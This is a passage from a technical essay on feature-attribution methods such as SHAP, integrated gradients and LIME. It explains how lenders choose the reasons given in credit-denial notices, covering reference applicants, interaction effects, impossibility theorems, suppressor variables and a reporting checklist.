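A notice contains no numbers, which helps narrow the choice of test. Infidelity checks whether the attribution predicts the size of each change in the model's output, a claim the applicant never receives. A list of reasons could still mean that the denial depended on them, which is closer to comprehensiveness. It could mean that they were enough for a denial by themselves, which is closer to sufficiency. It could also mean that they account for the largest shares of the difference in score between this applicant and an approved one.

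### How Wells Fargo's researchers select reasons

A procedure from the US bank Wells Fargo uses the largest shares. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe the method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

1. Group features that measure much the same thing into one factor.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
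3. Switch the factors from the reference's values to the rejected applicant's values, and compute each factor's Shapley share of the change in the score.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. With five factors, the calculation takes $2^5 = 32$ runs of the model. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this task because a linear model fitted near the rejected applicant may be inaccurate as far away as the reference.

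They demonstrate the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features whose individual distributions come from credit bureau records. The model is a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late payments can never lower the predicted risk. Without such constraints, a notice could cite too few late payments as a reason for denial. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. On test data, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.7 per cent for an unconstrained network.

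The model rejects anyone with a default risk above 0.25. The reference has the 75th percentile value of every feature and a risk of 0.016. For two rejected applicants, the shares are:

| Factor | Applicant with risk 0.294 | Applicant with risk 0.858 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
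| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Credit utilisation | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

Grouping changes which reasons the second applicant would receive. Three of the ten features measure late payments, and separately they account for 31.3, 28.9 and 16.6 per cent of the difference. Without grouping, a notice with two reasons would list late payments twice and omit the short credit history, which accounts for 26.5 per cent. Grouping also avoids unrealistic combinations, such as an applicant with four past-due accounts who owes nothing on them.

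A lender can't get the group's share by adding up the separate shares. For late payments, the separate shares add up to 4.546, while the joint share is 4.476. The gap is larger for balances, where the separate shares add up to −0.173 and the joint share is −0.328. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that software such as TreeSHAP, which outputs a share for each feature, therefore can't generally supply the group's share. It also warns that a group may be too broad for a notice. For example, a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

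Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure contains an implicit test of faithfulness. Let $N$ be the $k$ factors in a notice and $D$ a random group of factors that the tester switches to the reference's values. Naming the $k$ largest shares gives the highest possible value of

$$\text{Corr}_D\left(s(x) - s(x \text{ with } D \text{ switched}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

when the random groups are weighted in a particular way. A good notice on this test is one where the risk falls most when the switched group includes many of the named factors. Because the procedure always gets the best possible result, a lender can't use this test as independent evidence for its notices. It has to justify the choices inside the test, starting with the reference applicant.

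### Which approved applicant to compare with

The reference in the Wells Fargo example is far stronger than an applicant needs to be for approval. In log-odds, the cut-off of 0.25 is −1.10, the applicant with a risk of 0.294 is at −0.88, and the reference is at −4.12. The shares therefore explain a difference of 3.24, but only 0.22 of it, about 7 per cent, separates the applicant from approval. The rest is the distance from the cut-off to the reference.

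This applicant's three credit inquiries in the past year received a share of 1.01 in log-odds before grouping. If each inquiry counted about equally, as the plots from Nair and colleagues suggest, one fewer would have lowered the log-odds by about 0.34, enough for approval. Yet the notice lists the age of the credit history first, with 59 per cent of the difference.

The reference can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose that each missing year of credit history adds 0.1 to the log-odds and each 10 percentage points of credit utilisation add 0.4. A rejected applicant has a 4-year history and 80 per cent utilisation. In this invented example, the shares are:

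| Reference | Share of credit history | Share of utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong applicant (30 years, 30%) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Applicant just inside the approval line (6 years, 40%) | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The comparison with applicants near the approval line correctly puts utilisation first among the reasons for denial. Short credit history comes first when the comparison is with the very strong applicant, but the lender approves people with histories almost as short, so history isn't what keeps this applicant from being approved.

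Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval line for three reasons. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, and one of the two official methods uses applicants at or just above the passing score. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their credit or correct a mistake. The law does not require this choice, since the other official method uses the average of all applicants.

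Nair and colleagues' procedure works with any approved reference. They discuss using the point on the approval line closest to the applicant, but note that the line is itself estimated from data and that a different reference for each applicant is hard to explain to customers. They also suggest finding the closest point by changing only features the applicant can improve. This would make the advice more practical, but it could leave out a principal reason that the applicant can't change, and the notice must disclose such reasons too.

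A lender can avoid relying on a single profile by computing the shares against several approved applicants and averaging them, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does. The average shares still add up to the average difference in score, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the lender chose suitable applicants.

### When two factors matter only together

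Even with a suitable reference, Shapley shares can direct an applicant to the wrong place. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payments) raises the log-odds by 3 and recent inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
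|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help more. If the applicant is 3.5 above the approval line, lower utilisation alone would have led to approval, but correcting either named factor alone would not. If the credit report overstates utilisation, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

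The standard measures also rank notices for this applicant in opposite orders. An alternative to the notice above could name credit history and delinquency. Correcting both named factors lowers the log-odds by 5.5 for the original notice and by 7 for the alternative, so the alternative has better comprehensiveness. If the named factors are the only adverse ones, they raise the log-odds by 5.5 for the original but only 3 for the alternative, because a short history has no effect without high utilisation. The original therefore has better sufficiency.

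Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is a flawed remedy. It counts the joint effect twice, so the four corrections add up to 13.5 when the total difference is 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose the model adds 7 if the history is short or utilisation is high, and this applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score 0, as the two sensors did in the fire alarm example. The notice would again name delinquency and inquiries, and an applicant who corrected those would still have the full penalty of 7. Shapley shares do better here because they give short history and high utilisation 3.5 each, which ranks them first.

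Regulation B requires the principal reasons but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect among them, so it doesn't settle which ranking to use. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain why dividing joint effects should determine what the applicant learns. Their objection is based on the purposes of the notice rather than on a trial with applicants, so it doesn't show how often real notices mislead people or whether a different ranking would help them get credit.

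Some of the difficulty comes from limiting the notice to two reasons. With four reasons, the lender in the example could name every factor, though real models usually have more than four factors. Grouping factors would also help. If the lender treated history and utilisation as one factor, that factor would have a share of 4 and come first, but the notice would then need to name both parts to be specific.

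Before sending a notice, a lender can look for such cases by rerunning the model with each factor corrected alone and then with each pair corrected. For ten factors, this takes 55 runs. If correcting a factor missing from the notice would have been enough for approval, the lender has a good reason to add it.

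## Why success in one application does not carry over to another

A lender that corrects one factor and reruns its model sees how the model responds to that correction. SHAP and integrated gradients make a different comparison, often with a baseline far from the applicant, but people tend to read their scores as predictions of that response. In a study of cancer trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model responds when a feature changes.

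### Completeness and linearity

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, here in a version that allows a whole distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

The second is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score must equal the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

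When a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score. Suppose the baseline is uniform on $[0, 1]$:

| Model | Input | Output | Average output | Attribution | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |
| $f(x) = 1 - x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output falls |
| $f(x) = x$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 0 at $x = 1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Output falls |

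At 0.5, both straight lines score 0, although they respond to the feature in opposite directions. They tie only at this point. At 0.8 they would score 0.3 and −0.3, so the scores would distinguish them. But a model with a bend can have the same output and score as $f(x) = x$ at 0.8 and still respond to the feature in the opposite direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues use this freedom in their proof. They keep the model's behaviour fixed near the input and change it further away until the average output produces whatever score they want. For inputs with many features, they choose models that depend on only one feature, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

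To state the result, take any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "a positive score means that raising the feature raises the output". Specificity is the rule's chance of being right about models of the first kind, and sensitivity is its chance of being right about models of the second, each for the least favourable model. For every such rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

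Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can improve on it.

The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also requires the set of possible models to be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Worst cases could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over simple models. Take $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline averages 0 and its square averages 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, or for 31 per cent of the models. In general, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This result needs the condition that the baseline averages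 0, which the printed version omits. With a single baseline of 0.9, close to the input, the signs differ for only about 1 per cent of the models. A nearby baseline can therefore make the score's sign a much better guide to the slope's, which is a further argument for comparing a rejected applicant with someone near the approval line.

Experiments on real data gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved single features by up to 10 per cent of their range and tested how well the scores predicted the direction of the response and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image result matters less in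 practice because it concerns single pixels, and people read heatmaps by region.

### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to fix the question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it. Suppose the output cannot change faster than at rate $L$, and the user wants to know whether a feature can move it by $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values within that distance raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability

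$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each run has a 0.4 chance of finding the effect, so five runs find it 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, the chance per run falls to about $0.4^{10}$, or 1 in 10,000, which fits the figure of roughly 20,000 runs that Bilodeau and colleagues give for a detection rate above 90 per cent. By the same calculation, 20 features would take about 200 million runs. An applicant who asks only about one specific correction needs one run.

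For very small changes, the gradient is enough to answer the question without a search. It is 1 for $f(x) = x$ and −1 for $f(x) = 1 - x$, so it distinguishes the two models, which SHAP could not do.

The theorem limits what a user can conclude from scores that have completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties. The theorem also does not show that SHAP misleads users about any particular model. A user who knows that the model is linear can calculate a feature's slope by dividing its score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average, unless that difference is 0.

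### What a user has to know about the model

If scores alone are not enough, some knowledge of the model is also needed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues work out how much knowledge is needed in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone does not rule out.

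By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other applicants into tiny regions of their own and predict anything for them without changing the SHAP values. A tree of limited depth can create only so many regions, so the SHAP values eventually restrict what it can predict for other applicants.

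Likewise, gradients are informative if there is a known limit on how fast the slope changes. Without such a limit, they are uninformative because the model may behave quite differently a short distance away. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving users information about the model's stability along with the explanation.

These results concern tabular data with continuous features. Real applicants often have the same value for features such as the number of late payments, so the argument about deep trees does not apply to them directly. Being informative is also a low standard. The proof for trees of depth $K$ uses more than $2^K$ cases, or more than 1,024 for a depth of 10. A forest of 500 trees with six levels each is equivalent to a single tree with up to 3,000 levels, so the guarantee has little practical value for such a model.

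### One approximation for each neighbourhood

Even when users know enough about a model to interpret the scores, they still have to choose a method. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the full model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

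The neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ determines the changes $\xi$ to the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the changed inputs. The methods differ only in these two choices:

| Method | Changes to the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
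| LIME | Features switched off, with more weight on copies close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

The other two methods are gradient times input and a version of LIME for continuous data. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

A linear model can't match a curved one everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between $f$ and the best simple model. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, a slope of 0 is exact near $x = 2$, but integrated gradients uses the average slope from 0 to 2, which is 0.5.

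The way a test alters inputs can also decide which method does best. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A perturbation test therefore favours methods that use similar perturbations, which is probably one reason why rankings of methods change between benchmarks.

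Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that recovers the model's weights when the model is linear. This criterion favours the gradient and SmoothGrad over SHAP for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for binary features. None of the eight methods suits features with more than two discrete values.

The type of data can rule out some attribution methods, but the choice among the rest depends on the user's question. For example, the gradient and the contribution measured from a baseline can both describe a linear model correctly. A loan applicant who wants to know how the score changes when a feature increases by one unit needs the gradient, while a lender dividing a difference in scores among the features needs the contributions.

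### A feature the model needs and the outcome does not

Doctors and scientists often want to learn about patients or genes rather than about the model, and then even a perfectly faithful attribution can mislead them. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they carry no information about the outcome by themselves.

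They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a good model has to correct for age before it can use the blood pressure reading. In a simplified version, $z$ is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for the others, and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance that affects both measurements:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

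The model is always right because it subtracts the disturbance. If $d$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a model using $x_1$ alone could identify the disease at most 69 per cent of the time, and one using $x_2$ alone could do no better than chance.

With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the scores $x_1$ and $-x_2$. For two patients who both have the disease, the results are:

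| $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the patient with $d = -1$, the scores attribute the whole prediction to the feature that is unrelated to the disease. They are still faithful, because setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output by exactly the amount they imply. They would also pass removal tests, since the model's accuracy drops from 100 to 69 per cent without $x_2$. But a doctor who saw a score of −3 for age might wrongly conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease.

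Changing a feature in the model's input is also different from changing it in a real patient. A tester can alter $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed, which changes the output. In a real patient, a change in $d$ alters both measurements and leaves the output the same.

Haufe and colleagues report that the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods all give scores to suppressors. In hiring, an auditor who sees a high score for a protected attribute such as sex therefore can't tell from the score whether the model uses the attribute to predict performance or, conversely, to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

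They therefore propose the statistical association property, which requires that a feature get a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The Pattern family of methods satisfies this property under certain conditions by relating the model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the output is unrelated to $x_2$, so these methods would give $x_2$ a score of 0.

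For some purposes, the requirement is too strict. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant occurs in half the population, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so neither could get a score under the requirement, although together they determine whether a person has the disease. Haufe and colleagues themselves list discovering such interactions as one purpose of explanations.

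A score of 0 for $x_2$ would also be the wrong answer for an engineer who wants to know which measurements the model can do without. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers, doctors and regulators ask different questions and no single explanation can answer all of them. They recommend first defining precisely what users need to know, then designing a method and testing it on data with known answers.

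### Equally accurate models that work differently

When explanations are scored against a known answer, that answer also has to be correct for the model under study. Several models can make nearly the same predictions in different ways, and statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that scoring explanations against one ideal answer hides the differences between these models.

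They compare two linear models that make similar predictions, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for its two features and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The measures of agreement from Krishna and colleagues depend only on which features rank highest, their order and their signs. By these measures, an explanation that gives the first feature the larger positive score agrees perfectly with both models, although the first feature's weight is 2.3 times the second's in one model and 1.7 times in the other.

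The argument is strongest against answers that do not depend on the model, such as a region an expert has marked on an image. It is weaker against known-answer tests in general, because a measure that compared the sizes of the scores would distinguish the two linear models, and researchers who build a network by hand can work out the right answer for it.

Rawal and colleagues propose that an evaluation of explanations should depend on the individual case and on the model, but not on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Their measure, AXE, follows all three principles. For each case, it takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and uses only those to find the most similar real cases, without creating any artificial inputs. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original case.

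One test of AXE used ten models that relied on a protected attribute such as race or sex. The models behaved differently on unrealistic inputs, which made other features look important. AXE always gave the best score to the explanation that named the protected attribute. Two measures based on changing the inputs failed in half of their 20 comparisons.

This was a favourable test for AXE, because each model used only one feature, which was enough to predict the output almost perfectly. A high AXE score shows that a feature predicts the model's output, but not that the model uses it. If a lender's model used postcode, and postcode closely matched race, an explanation that named race would score nearly as well as one that named postcode. Conversely, the model needs the suppressor $x_2$, but an explanation that ranked it first would score poorly because $x_2$ can't predict the output by itself.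 Rawal and colleagues tested only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data.

### A checklist for reporting attributions

There is no agreed definition of a good attribution that journals or regulators could enforce. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a survey of explainability papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. Most papers proposed new methods, and very few dealt with definitions, evaluation or applications.

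In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a more modest step, a checklist of ten items that authors should report whenever they use an attribution:

| Part | What authors should state |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the exact output they are explaining; what counts as a feature and how they processed the scores for display; the baseline |
| Method | What it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; which mathematical properties the method satisfies; the number of samples, random seeds and likely error |
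| Evidence | The result of a sanity check with random weights or shuffled labels; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could apply |

With this information, another researcher could reproduce the scores and see which comparison they are based on. For example, the researcher could see that two SHAP analyses with different baselines address different questions. Sarpong and Commey also warn that results from one type of data do not automatically apply to another.

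The checklist does not specify which method or baseline to use or set a pass mark for the evidence. No item covers who will use the explanation or what decision it should support. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal rather than an established standard.

One of their own examples shows how much is left to judgement. A credit-risk model is explained with TreeSHAP, using 1,000 applicants from the training data as the baseline, and the reported infidelity is 0.012. The example gives no measure of stability, although one is on the checklist. It also gives no infidelity score for random or all-zero attributions, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. The infidelity test adds a little noise to the applicant's data, while the SHAP scores compare the applicant with the 1,000 baseline applicants, so the test and the scores cover different ranges of inputs. A lender would still have to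 decide whether either comparison gives the right reasons for a denial.
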